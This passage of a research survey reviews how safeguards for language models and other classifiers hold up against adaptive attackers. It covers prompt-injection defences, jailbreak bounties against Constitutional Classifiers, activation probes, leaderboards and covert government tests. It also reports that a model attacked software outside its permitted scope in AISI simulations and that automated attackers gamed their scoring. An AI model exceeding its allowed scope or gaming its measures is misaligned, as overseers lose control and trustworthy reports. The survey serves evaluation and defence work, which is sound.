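The 1% figure is the most favourable to the defence because it comes from MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama that its developers had already trained to resist injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack beat Spotlighting in 28% of scenarios.

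The results for GPT-5 Mini show a different weakness of fixed tests. The fixed attack never worked on this model, even with no added defence, so a developer who tested a useless defence on it would also have reported a 0% attack success rate. The search still succeeded in 47% to 75% of scenarios. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences add no robustness, but Spotlighting appears to have helped here, since the search's success rate was 28 percentage points lower with it. That is a large difference for about 80 scenarios, although results vary a lot between searches.

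The fixed attack was tried only once, which explains part of the gap between the two figures in each cell. On Gemini and Llama, though, a typical successful search against either prompting defence took only 14 to 17 attempts.

### A contest with human attackers

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges built from ten models and five defences. The participants beat all 40 challenges without being told which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence, though they could see what the agent did in response to each submission.

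The contestants and the automated search both attempted the same 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each one, while the search succeeded in 69%, but this compares hundreds of people with a single run of the search. Of the three people who attempted all 29, one did better than the search, succeeding in 75%, and the other two did worse than it.

With Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% of submissions worked, but with MELON on Gemini 2.5 Pro the share rounds to zero. A developer could quote the MELON figure as evidence of near-perfect security, even though somebody won that challenge too. Success rates per submission also don't reliably measure what a defence adds. On four of the six models in the Spotlighting challenge, a larger share of submissions worked with the defence than without it. The contest paid for the shortest working attack, so people had a reason to keep submitting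 variations of attacks that had already succeeded.

### Why training on known attacks does not carry over

A developer who trains a model on known attacks minimises its average loss on those attacks, and any feature that separates them from harmless text helps reduce that loss. If the attacks all share a turn of phrase, the model can learn to react to the phrase without learning to recognise an instruction that the user did not give. An attacker can then drop the phrase and still get what he wants.

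In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that several kinds of defence judge whether text resembles a known injection, when they should judge whether the agent's next action serves the user's request. He and colleagues add that more training examples may not help. An automated attacker rewarded only for success tends to repeat whatever works, so thousands of new examples may all use the same idea.

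The results for Llama and MetaSecAlign in the table above show how little such training can achieve. It reduced the fixed attack's success rate from 35% to 5%, but the search's only from 100% to 96%. It did slow the attacker down, raising the median number of attempts in a successful search from 14 to 37.

Adversarial training works better when the developer keeps generating new attacks against the model as it learns, because the model cannot memorise a fixed set. Even then, the protection depends on how strong those attacks are. Athalye and colleagues describe a defence whose authors added adversarial training with a weak attack and reported 80% accuracy. A stronger attack reduced this to 30%, while ordinary adversarial training without the extra defence kept accuracy at about 50%. The protection also covers only the kinds of change the developer tried, as with McFadden and colleagues' hardened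 malware detectors.

### What a convincing evaluation contains

A convincing evaluation starts by stating a threat model and making a claim that somebody else could prove wrong. Athalye and colleagues give the example of claiming that a classifier keeps 90% accuracy against an attacker who has full access to it and can change each pixel by at most 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also want authors to publish their code and trained model so that others can test the claim.

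Testers should know the defence and design their attacks after it is finished. If the developer then changes it, the testers have to start again. When Nasr and colleagues tested the MELON defence on Llama 3.3 70B, their search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defence and 95% with a full description of it.

If testers use several attacks, they should count an input as a failure when any of them succeeds. Suppose two attacks each fool a classifier on 40% of images, with no overlap. The average success rate is 40%, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on 80%.

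Testers also need to check that their attacks work. Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs. An attack with no limit on how far it may alter the image should always succeed, and raising the limit should never make an attack less successful. If random guessing finds mistakes that a careful search missed, the search is faulty.

Automatic scoring can fail too. Nasr and colleagues found that some of their automated attackers learned to raise their scores without achieving the attacker's goal, so they checked the successful attacks by hand. An evaluation should also report how well the system completes ordinary tasks, because an agent that refuses everything is very hard to hijack. PIGuard had the lowest attack success rate of the four filters, but with it Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of ordinary tasks, down from 74%.

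Nasr and colleagues recommend testing defences with people as well as automated search, since each can find attacks the other misses. They suggest academic authors spend some time trying to break their own defence by hand and make it easy for others to try. A company can pay outsiders to try to break its defence, as Anthropic has for its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations with its chatbot Claude.

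The results should then show attack success at several levels of effort, with the budget stated, as in a security evaluation curve. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li) tested recent models in 21 scenarios with language models as the attackers. With the same scenarios and scoring, the attack success rate was 0% to 1% on the first attempt and 8.3% to 19.0% after 15 rounds. Combining three attacking models found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. An overall rate can also hide a serious weakness. Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower overall rate than GPT-5.4 (8.3% against 11.1%), but attacks on it succeeded 60% of the time in one scenario where GPT-5.4's rate was 7%.

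The attacker's budget also matters outside prompt attacks. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) found that defences meant to stop people from retraining a published model for harmful uses mostly wore off when the attacker trained for longer than the original tests allowed.

*RAISED* (2026), which proposes a defence against prompt injection, interprets a failed attack with unusual care. An automated adaptive attack made no progress because it never received a useful signal. The paper does not count this failure as evidence of robustness and limits its claim to fixed attacks.

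### The objection that no attacker has an unlimited budget

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a large amount of computing power, which few real attackers have. They do so because they wanted to find out whether each defence works, not how much computation it takes to break. They accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it would take more computation than anyone can perform, as with encryption, but they don't think this applies to a defence that can be broken in a day on ordinary hardware. Athalye and colleagues argued similarly in 2018 that a defence is no more robust if an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one.

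This reply is convincing when a developer claims that a defence is robust. It is less useful to an operator who only needs to make attacks not worth the effort. For that operator, the difference between 14 attempts and 37 might matter, depending on how much effort actual criminals are willing to make. But attackers did not need an unlimited budget to break the prompting defences, which failed after a small number of attempts on Gemini and Llama.

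A better objection is that the automated attacker in the filter tests received the filter's confidence score, which an operator can keep secret. The contestants beat every challenge without that score, but the contest allowed unlimited failed attempts, and an operator who closes suspicious accounts would not.

Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that their results are not comparable across defences. They kept each defence's original benchmark where they could and chose whichever attack seemed most likely to work, because they wanted to show that current evaluations are misleading. A buyer therefore cannot use their figures to rank all twelve defences. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) add in *AutoDojo* that attacks involving a person are hard to reproduce or run on a large scale.

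### New tests in 2026

Ma and colleagues built a fully automated test that needs fewer resources. Their attacker does not know which defence is in place, sees only whether an attack succeeds, and gets a small number of attempts. They tested ten defences on five models and found that fixed benchmarks often made the defences look much better than they were. PIGuard, for example, blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini but let through 28.0% of the adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues measured much higher rates for PIGuard on other models, from 49% to 71%, so both studies found that fixed tests overstate its protection, but they differ on by how much.

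Attacks succeeded much more often when the user had let the text the agent read determine its actions. Some defences did protect agents, especially those that restrict what an agent may do instead of trying to recognise an attack. Nasr and colleagues left out one group of these restrictive defences, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads anything untrusted, because their attacks would have been bound to fail in most of the scenarios. The failure of the twelve defences they tested is therefore little evidence about that approach, which they expect to work only for a limited range of tasks.

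He and colleagues retested seven defences on a small model, Qwen3-4B. The most successful attack on each defence had an average success rate of 21.7% among fixed attacks and 41.8% among adaptive ones. On a second model the gap was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of adaptation, because they ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40, which they had selected as vulnerable.

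Separate evidence also exists against Circuit Breakers, one of the twelve. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites a result by Schwinn and Geisler, who made three changes to an attack from the original evaluation and then beat both published Circuit Breakers models 100% of the time.

Some developers have tested new defences against adaptive attacks from the start. To build RETA, He and colleagues trained an agent against an automated attacker that earned extra reward for variety, and taught the agent to check each action against the user's request. None of six adaptive attacks succeeded more than 10% of the time, and the average success rates on two models were 2.92% and 3.75%. *SelfGrader* (2026) also reports stable results for a jailbreak detector against attackers who could use its feedback. Both teams ran the tests themselves, as did the developers of nearly all thirteen defences that Tramèr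 and colleagues broke, so people who are trying to break the new defences still need to confirm the low figures.

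## How well do the classifiers that guard language models hold up?

A safeguard classifier screens what goes into or comes out of a language model to block misuse. Developers also train the models to refuse harmful requests, so the classifier is a backup for when that training fails. It scores how harmful a conversation is and stops the reply if the score passes a threshold. Most users never trigger it, but a few want the answers it blocks and can keep rewording a request until one version gets through, much as Lowd and Meek's spammer did with his test messages.

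In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a universal jailbreak as a way of prompting that reliably gets highly detailed, harmful answers to the vast majority of questions in a field such as chemical weapons. They focus on these jailbreaks, rather than on wordings that may get only one question past the safeguards, because an untrained person trying to make such a weapon would need help with many steps and could not tell a wrong answer from a right one.

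### Training a classifier from written rules

Sharma and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic start from a "constitution", a plain-English list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Their rules on chemical weapons permit explaining high-school chemistry and forbid helping to purify restricted chemicals. They use a language model without safety training to write questions and answers of both kinds. They then translate and reword these examples, apply known jailbreak techniques to them, and use a model to generate new attacks from descriptions of old ones.

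Anthropic can add a rule and generate labelled examples before an attack, so it isn't slowed by waiting for labels, as the operator of a spam filter is. But the developer still chooses the distribution of the training data, and an attacker has no reason to stay within it.

The first version used one classifier to read the user's input and another to read the model's output as it appeared. After each token (a word or piece of a word), the output classifier estimated the probability that the complete reply would be harmful. The system cut the reply off the first time this estimate passed a threshold. It could not take back text already on the screen, and a single mistaken high score was enough to cut off a harmless reply.

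### The bug bounty of 2024 and its result

Red-teaming means paying or assigning people to attack a system so that its developers find the failures before it is put into use. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes, and estimate that 183 actively took part. The participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic told them how the system was built, offered up to $15,000 per report, and paid $95,000 in total.

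Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs and self-reports that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They warn that relying on self-reports may make the estimate too high.

An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high for relevant detail as an unguarded model's answers. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, although nine succeeded on more than six. When answers had to match the unguarded model's level of detail, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and no participant succeeded on more than six across all their reports combined.

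One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. The team traced it to a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged a reply, and did not count it against the classifiers. That is a fair way to judge the classifiers, but an attacker can exploit a failure in any part of the system.

Attackers found it much easier to get an answer to one question than to all ten. At the half-detail level, four reports contained an answer to the hardest question and more than 30 contained an answer to the easiest. Some of these answers would probably be of little use to a criminal, because many of the best scores came from exploiting the grading system, with answers less useful than the scores implied.

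Sharma and colleagues use a simple calculation to argue that an amateur who gets only some of the answers he needs would still be far from a weapon. They assume he needs to complete several steps in order and has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer on each. For ten steps, his chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. They present this as an illustration, since it treats the steps as independent and equally hard. It also leaves out an attacker who gets six answers from the language model and looks for the other four elsewhere.

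The prototype that withstood the bounty refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which is far too much for a public service. The team then built a version with smaller classifiers, many more examples of harmless content and new thresholds. On 5,000 real conversations, this version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. It increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

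The later version blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts in a fixed set, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. The set used techniques that the team had kept out of part of the training process, and some of the attacks were designed for systems with classifiers. But nobody revised the attacks in response to this version's refusals. The bounty's participants spent their 4,720 hours on an earlier version that was too strict to use. They never attacked the later version, which is the one with the 0.38-point increase.

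### Cheaper screening with activation probes

Further red-teaming exposed weaknesses in the two-classifier design, partly because the output classifier read each answer without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier" that reads the question and answer together. This increased the compute needed for the safeguards by about 50%, so they looked for a way to avoid running a large classifier on every conversation.

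One solution has two stages. A classifier that takes little compute screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate one. The first stage does not refuse anything by itself, so its threshold can be low enough to catch nearly all known attacks, even if this causes many false alarms.

The first stage of the final design is an activation probe. A language model computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations, as it processes each token. The probe adds up these activations using learned weights, as Lowd and Meek's filters did with words, and converts the total into a probability of harm. An attacker can change the activations only through the text he sends.

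The probe requires very little additional computation because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on all layers of a published model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, some 21,000 times as many.

A probe trained in the simplest way would learn to flag harmless openings, because the training label covers the whole conversation and some harmful conversations begin harmlessly. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give more weight in training to the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful. They also average its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word does not block a reply. Removing either change made the probe easier to evade in tests on about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier red-teaming.

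The probe also makes different mistakes from an ordinary classifier. Its scores correlated less closely with a separate classifier's scores than the scores of two separate classifiers did with each other. The probe and a classifier together missed fewer attacks than either did alone. In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which decides using a weighted average of the probe's and the classifier's scores.

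The table compares this system with its predecessors. An attack counts as a high-risk failure if it got answers to more than five of the eight target questions and each of those answers scored at least half as high for detail as an unguarded model's. The cost column gives the extra computing the safeguards need, as a percentage of what the two-classifier system needs.

| System | Red-teaming attempts | High-risk failures | Relative cost | Production traffic refused |
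|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

In an estimated 1,736 hours of testing the last system, red-teamers found one high-risk failure, which took them 30 hours. No attack got the model to answer all eight questions at the half-detail level. Anthropic measured the refusal rate in December 2025 by running the system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

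The reduction in compute is large and easy to verify, but the improvement in the refusal rate is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% with the 2025 version's 0.38%. However, the two-classifier system in their table had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems had lower rates than the final one.

The failure rates overstate the evidence that the final system is harder to break than the two-classifier system. If both were equally easy to break, we would expect about 3.7 high-risk failures in 198,000 attempts, but there would still be a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The 12% figure is correct only if the attempts were independent, and most were probably variations on earlier ones, which weakens the evidence further.

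An attacker who gets past a classifier may get worse answers from the model. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks, of the kinds that had beaten the old classifiers, on a set of difficult science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% without an attack to 49% under one and 32.3% under the other. They don't find this very reassuring, because the large difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

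### What red-teaming hours can show

If people find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate, a tester who saw none in 4,720 hours could be 95% confident that the rate is below one per 1,600 hours. If the true number of hours was at the bottom of the estimated range, that limit would be one per 1,100 hours.

However, real attackers learn as they go, so hours worked by different people cannot simply be added together. If the 183 active participants did all the work in the first bounty, they averaged about 26 hours each. The only attack that answered all eight questions at the half-detail level against the exchange classifier took 100 hours to find. If a bypass takes one person 100 hours of learning from their own failures, 183 people who each stop after 26 hours will not find it.

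Whether a classifier holds up also depends on who attacks it and with what tools. The bounty for the two-stage system without a probe produced no jailbreak that drew out answers matching an unguarded model's on every question. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and substantial effort. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a tool may need to put in few hours of work.

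A bounty reveals only the bypasses that people report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. A criminal with a working jailbreak would have even less reason to report it. Sharma and colleagues add that their participants could collect a payout for answers with half the detail an unguarded model would give, and might have found stronger attacks if paid more.

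In some respects, the bounty was a harder test of the system than ordinary misuse would be. Participants knew the design and could resubmit a report after learning which answers had reached the threshold, whereas an amateur seldom knows whether an answer is any good.

Many hours of attacks without a universal jailbreak are therefore good evidence that no easy one exists, since at least one of 183 motivated people would probably have found it. They are much weaker evidence that a patient expert team would fail to find one, and no evidence about a later version of the system. Hours of attack are most useful for comparing two systems that similar people have attacked under the same rules.

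### How much do safeguards differ between models?

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, is less reassuring than Anthropic's bounties. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose about 40-fold between two leading models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute, reports that this time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours.

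Seven hours is far less than the totals from Anthropic's bounties, but the figures cover different systems and tests. AISI's staff are also specialists who sometimes have unusual access. CyberScoop reports that in 2025 OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without safeguards, and access to its internal safety monitors. Testers with that much help should find flaws sooner than an outsider would, so their times probably understate how long criminals would need.

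Protection also varies with the subject of the request. Davies reports that getting past safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. He found that a model's general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, and he attributes gains in resistance to engineering investment. If he is right, developers cannot expect safeguards to improve just because the next model is more capable.

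The nonprofit research group FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions in July 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks them by the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak.

FAR.AI tested each model with 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones, all built from more than 60 publicly documented techniques. It counted an attack as universal if the attack worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one of five fields, such as explosives or cybersecurity. The table gives the results from the group's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026).

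| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | more than $14,200 |

The failures of Grok and Gemini are conclusive, and random search alone found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 18 for Gemini. The zero counts for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol show that these models resist combinations of published techniques, but they do not rule out a new attack designed for one of them, like those Nasr and colleagues used. FAR.AI calls its standard a floor, and the $14,200 is a lower limit for this method of search.

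The gap between developers also limits what the best safeguards can achieve. FAR.AI points out that someone refused by one model can take the same request to another. If both models could provide the help they need, they need to pay only for the cheaper jailbreak, here $58, however strong the other model's safeguards are.

### The US government's covert tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 without telling their developers. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, investigators randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a bomb scenario and the other two to an attack on the electrical grid. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the investigators planned to stop each test when the chatbot gave potentially feasible information, or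 after 24 working hours if it gave none.

All four chatbots triggered some safeguard, such as a refusal, but all gave usable information in less than 12 hours of testing. The GAO withheld its methods and did not say which chatbot gave which result. It checked the plans through expert consultations and site visits, and judged them largely viable, though IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* notes errors such as inaccurate maps.

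One test per chatbot is enough to show that its safeguards could fail, but not to estimate how often they fail or to rank the companies. MeriTalk reports that the GAO acknowledged both limits. The GAO did not compare the chatbots with an ordinary internet search, so the tests do not show how much help the models added. The tests also provide little evidence about Constitutional Classifiers, because the published versions target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which neither scenario involved.

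OpenAI's reply shows how an average can hide a failure. Brinsa reports that the company reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found that three, or about 1%, fell short of its current policy. The GAO judged the conversation by what its investigators could do with all the answers combined, and by that measure the safeguards failed.

According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI also replayed the requests on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported more refusals and safer answers. The GAO's report contains no confirmation of this from outside the company. The replay used fixed requests that the investigators had adapted to the older model's answers, so even if the result is accurate, it doesn't measure how the newer model responds to requests adapted to its own answers.

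### Safeguards on models that can hack

Safeguards matter more as the models behind them become more capable. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI tested it with its cyber classifiers switched off (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). In a simulation, the model completed an attack on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour, so they have to handle harmful actions that no user requested as well as users trying to get past them.

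In December 2026, AISI published a harder test, again with the safeguards disabled, in which models had to take control of part of a simulated company network with strong defences. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost of $168 per success for GPT-6.2 Astra. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

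These tests measure what an attacker could gain by getting past the classifiers, not how hard it is to get past them. AISI lists safeguards and monitoring among the barriers real criminals would face in using this ability. They would also have to get into a network and avoid its security team.

The expense of finding a jailbreak deters attackers less if they can reuse it. FAR.AI's lower limit for the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for the older GPT-5.6 Sol is $14,200. Suppose a criminal spent that much to find one for a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra. Over 100 attacks, the search would add $142 to the cost of each, less than the $168 per attack for running the model. If the developer fixed the jailbreak after the first attack, the criminal would have spent the whole $14,200 on that one attack.

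## Do real attackers behave like the worst case?

Researchers devised most of the attacks described so far, often with a copy of the classifier, its confidence scores or thousands of free attempts. Some security specialists object that criminals seldom work this way, and that worst-case research therefore prepares defenders for the wrong opponent. Some of these critics think real attackers are less skilled than researchers assume, while others think they have more freedom, because nobody makes them keep their changes small.

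### Who needs an unnoticeable change?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues examined how much freedom real attackers have. They found well over fifty papers on defences that assumed the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may alter it only slightly. Many of these papers justified the assumption by the danger of changes that people cannot see. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to work within such a limit, and sorted the cases they found by what the attacker has to preserve.

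| What the attacker must preserve | Example |
|---|---|
| An exact likeness to a given original | No convincing example found |
| The content of a given original | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match illegally |
| An unsuspicious appearance | Getting a banned person past face-recognition cameras and guards |
| A message or a function | Spam and malware |
| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

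Whether real attackers behave like the worst case depends largely on who sees the input. Viewers of an illegal stream are on the attacker's side and will put up with an obviously altered picture. A guard is trying to keep intruders out but has never seen the intruder's undisguised face, so the disguise only has to look like somebody's face. In the case of a stop sign altered to fool a self-driving car, Gilmer and colleagues point out that a vandal could knock the sign over instead, which works every time and takes no knowledge of machine learning.

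They also tested attacks that ignore the usual limit on pixel changes. They chose a defence for images of handwritten digits that nobody had yet broken within its stated limit. When they altered the background as much as they liked but left the digit readable, the defence's accuracy fell to 0%. In a second attack, they drew a line across the image at a random angle, without using any knowledge of the model, and needed a median of six tries to find an error. The defence's published adversarial error may have been accurate, but it was of very little use for predicting how the defence would perform against an attacker who is free to make visible changes.

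Gilmer and colleagues describe their scenarios as sketches, and someone could still find a setting that requires invisible changes. Goodfellow, a co-author, adds that research on small changes is useful basic science regardless of its relevance to security.

### Evasions found in use

Illegal businesses advertise on Chinese social media with pornographic pictures that carry their contact details. The platforms forbid such pictures, so the advertisers disguise them. For *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) collected about 4.04 million images from Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo. Their program picked out images containing text or a QR code, located the regions showing people, and checked those regions separately for explicit content. It then ran the explicit images through four widely used detectors, including Google's and Baidu's, and kept the images that at least one missed.

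They confirmed more than 4,000 such images. The distortions, such as blur and added noise, were obvious to a human viewer, yet 35.6% of the images got past all four detectors. That figure is not the advertisers' success rate, because the sample included only images that got past at least one detector and left out any that the platforms had already blocked.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, studied a commercial phishing detector, which looks for web pages that imitate a company's site to steal passwords. It combines several image classifiers that recognise features such as logos and login forms. In July 2022 it processed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain, for analysts to check. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that looked like possible deliberate evasions. The rest, about 98%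 of the pages they examined, had confused the detector through ordinary distribution shift, for example by showing a company's new logo that was not in the training data.

On the 100 remaining pages, Apruzzese and colleagues counted eleven kinds of trick and 147 uses of them, so many pages combined more than one. Most of the tricks stopped the software from reading a company's name or logo, and phishers have used some of them for decades. None required following the classifier's gradient, as researchers do when they search for adversarial images, but Apruzzese and colleagues could not rule out that somebody had done so. In their conference slides, they ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

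Many attackers could not run such a search. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company Meta, describe how Facebook fights spam. Facebook checks whether a program is operating the account, whether the account is genuine, and whether it behaves like a normal user's. The fourth and last layer is a content classifier of the kind that researchers attack. Unlike Lowd and Meek's spammer, who got a clear answer to every test message, a spammer blocked by Facebook does not learn which layer stopped him, and he may get a different response when he posts the same thing again. The first layer also blocks the rapid, repeated queries that a search needs.

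Tests on real services also suggest that published success rates are too high. Earlier researchers had reported fooling image classifiers more than 95% of the time with fewer than 1,000 queries and no other access to the model. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that the same kind of attack worked less well on commercial cloud services, and attributes the difference to common mistakes in the earlier tests.

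Public records contain few cases of the attacks that researchers study. In August 2022 Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures, and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases that others had presented as real-world attacks, mostly from a catalogue kept by the US research organisation MITRE. In these cases, the attacker often had no malicious intent or the attack took place only in research. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of people who build machine learning systems, concludes that attacks on these systems are worth monitoring but less common than ordinary security incidents.

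Raff, Benaroch and Farris infer that most applications may not immediately need models that resist adversarial inputs. Such models cost more and are less accurate on ordinary inputs, and a different system design may remove the risk more cheaply. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which one hardened image classifier was a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers of exactly the assumed kind were present at least 7.1% of the time.

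### Programs that must run and messages that must persuade

Reality also restricts what an attacker can do to an input. In a feature-space attack, such as the one Li and colleagues tried on a Windows detector, the altered numbers may not correspond to any working program. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out four conditions for an attack on the program itself:

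- The attacker can use only the changes available to him, such as adding code but not removing it.
- The altered program must still do what the original did.
- It must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- The changes must survive any cleaning that the defender does first, such as deleting code that never runs.

Changes to a real program also have side effects. An attacker may want to add one feature typical of harmless apps, but the code that supplies it will usually add others, some of which may look suspicious.

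Pierazzi and colleagues tested how much these conditions protect a detector by writing a program that alters malicious Android apps while meeting all four. They trained two detectors on about two-thirds of a collection of about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, then ran the program on the malware in the rest. The detectors were Drebin, the linear detector that Kan and colleagues later tested for drift, and a hardened version of Drebin that spreads its weights more evenly, so that an attacker has to change more features.

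| | Drebin | Hardened version |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious test apps caught before the attack | 5,330 of 5,952 | 4,108 of 5,952 |
| Success of the attack on those apps | 100% | 100% |

The success rates exclude apps on which the code-editing software crashed. Altering an app usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than about 33 minutes. Hardening the detector forced the attacker to change more features, but this hardly mattered because a computer made the changes. Counting altered features can therefore overstate how hard a defence is to beat in practice. Hardening also reduced the share of unaltered malware that the detector caught from 90% to 69%.

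Unlike most malware authors, the attacker in this test knew everything about the detector. Both detectors examined only an app's code and declared properties, so the test provides no evidence about detectors that monitor what an app does when it runs. Pierazzi and colleagues checked that the altered apps installed and started, but they could not automatically test every function.

The need to persuade people seems to restrict attackers more. In a doctoral thesis on phishing, Ying Yuan reports that users are more likely to notice an evasive page if it contains typing errors. A phisher who misspells a word to get past a classifier may therefore lose some victims. The advertisers in *Stealthy Porn* similarly had to keep the contact details legible and enough of the picture clear to attract customers. The paper's detection program is built around those two needs. It found 85% of the disguised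 advertisements in the evaluation, and 91% of the images it flagged were disguised advertisements.

### Is a crude attack less dangerous?

An attacker only needs an input that the classifier gets wrong, whether or not a smaller change would also have worked. A victim who loses his password to a page with a blurred logo is as badly off as one who loses it to a mathematically optimal forgery. Attackers' use of crude methods is therefore poor evidence that classifiers are safe. It may even show that the classifiers are so weak that nobody has had to try anything harder. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, gave a similar reason for not prioritising adversarial examples. Apruzzese and colleagues quote him as saying that plenty of more common attacks already get past detection.

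Attackers may change their methods when defenders block the easy ones. A study of current attacks describes their best response to current defences, but they can respond differently to new ones.

Defenders also see mainly the attacks they catch. Suppose phishers send 1,000 crude pages and 100 sophisticated ones, and a detector catches 90% of the crude pages and 5% of the sophisticated ones. The defender's records will show 900 crude attacks and five sophisticated ones, and its analysts will conclude that sophisticated attacks are very rare. But 195 pages got through, and 95 of them, almost half, were sophisticated.

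The phishing study has this weakness. Apruzzese and colleagues examined only pages about which the detector was uncertain, so they could not have found pages that it confidently classified as harmless, which is what a skilled attacker would aim for. They also judged the pages from screenshots, which might not show very small changes. Yuan and colleagues' design is better here because they searched for images with their own program and included those that all four commercial detectors had missed. But their program could still find only the disguised images that it could recognise. The EMBER2024 files that every antivirus product missed at first show that undetected attacks exist.

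The scarcity of sophisticated attacks in public records is weak evidence that they are rare. A company that looks only at its own alerts would find few of them even if they were common. Crude attacks are certainly common and often succeed, but the evidence does not show that real attackers use nothing else.

### Methods that spread once a machine can do the work

An unusual method can also become common when it no longer takes skill, because criminals share and copy what works. In Yuan and colleagues' collection, a single campaign had used 1,325 disguised images to promote a group of illegal apps. Some advertisers appeared to have taken other people's images and replaced the contact details with their own, which they could do without knowing why the disguise worked.

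Artificial intelligence could speed this up, and among the studies considered here, spam offers the best evidence of adoption. Hao and colleagues estimated that language models were writing about half of spam less than two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, so spammers evidently take up a cheap tool quickly. But the estimate includes messages that spammers only used a model to proofread, so it does not measure how many use one to search for wordings that a filter misses.

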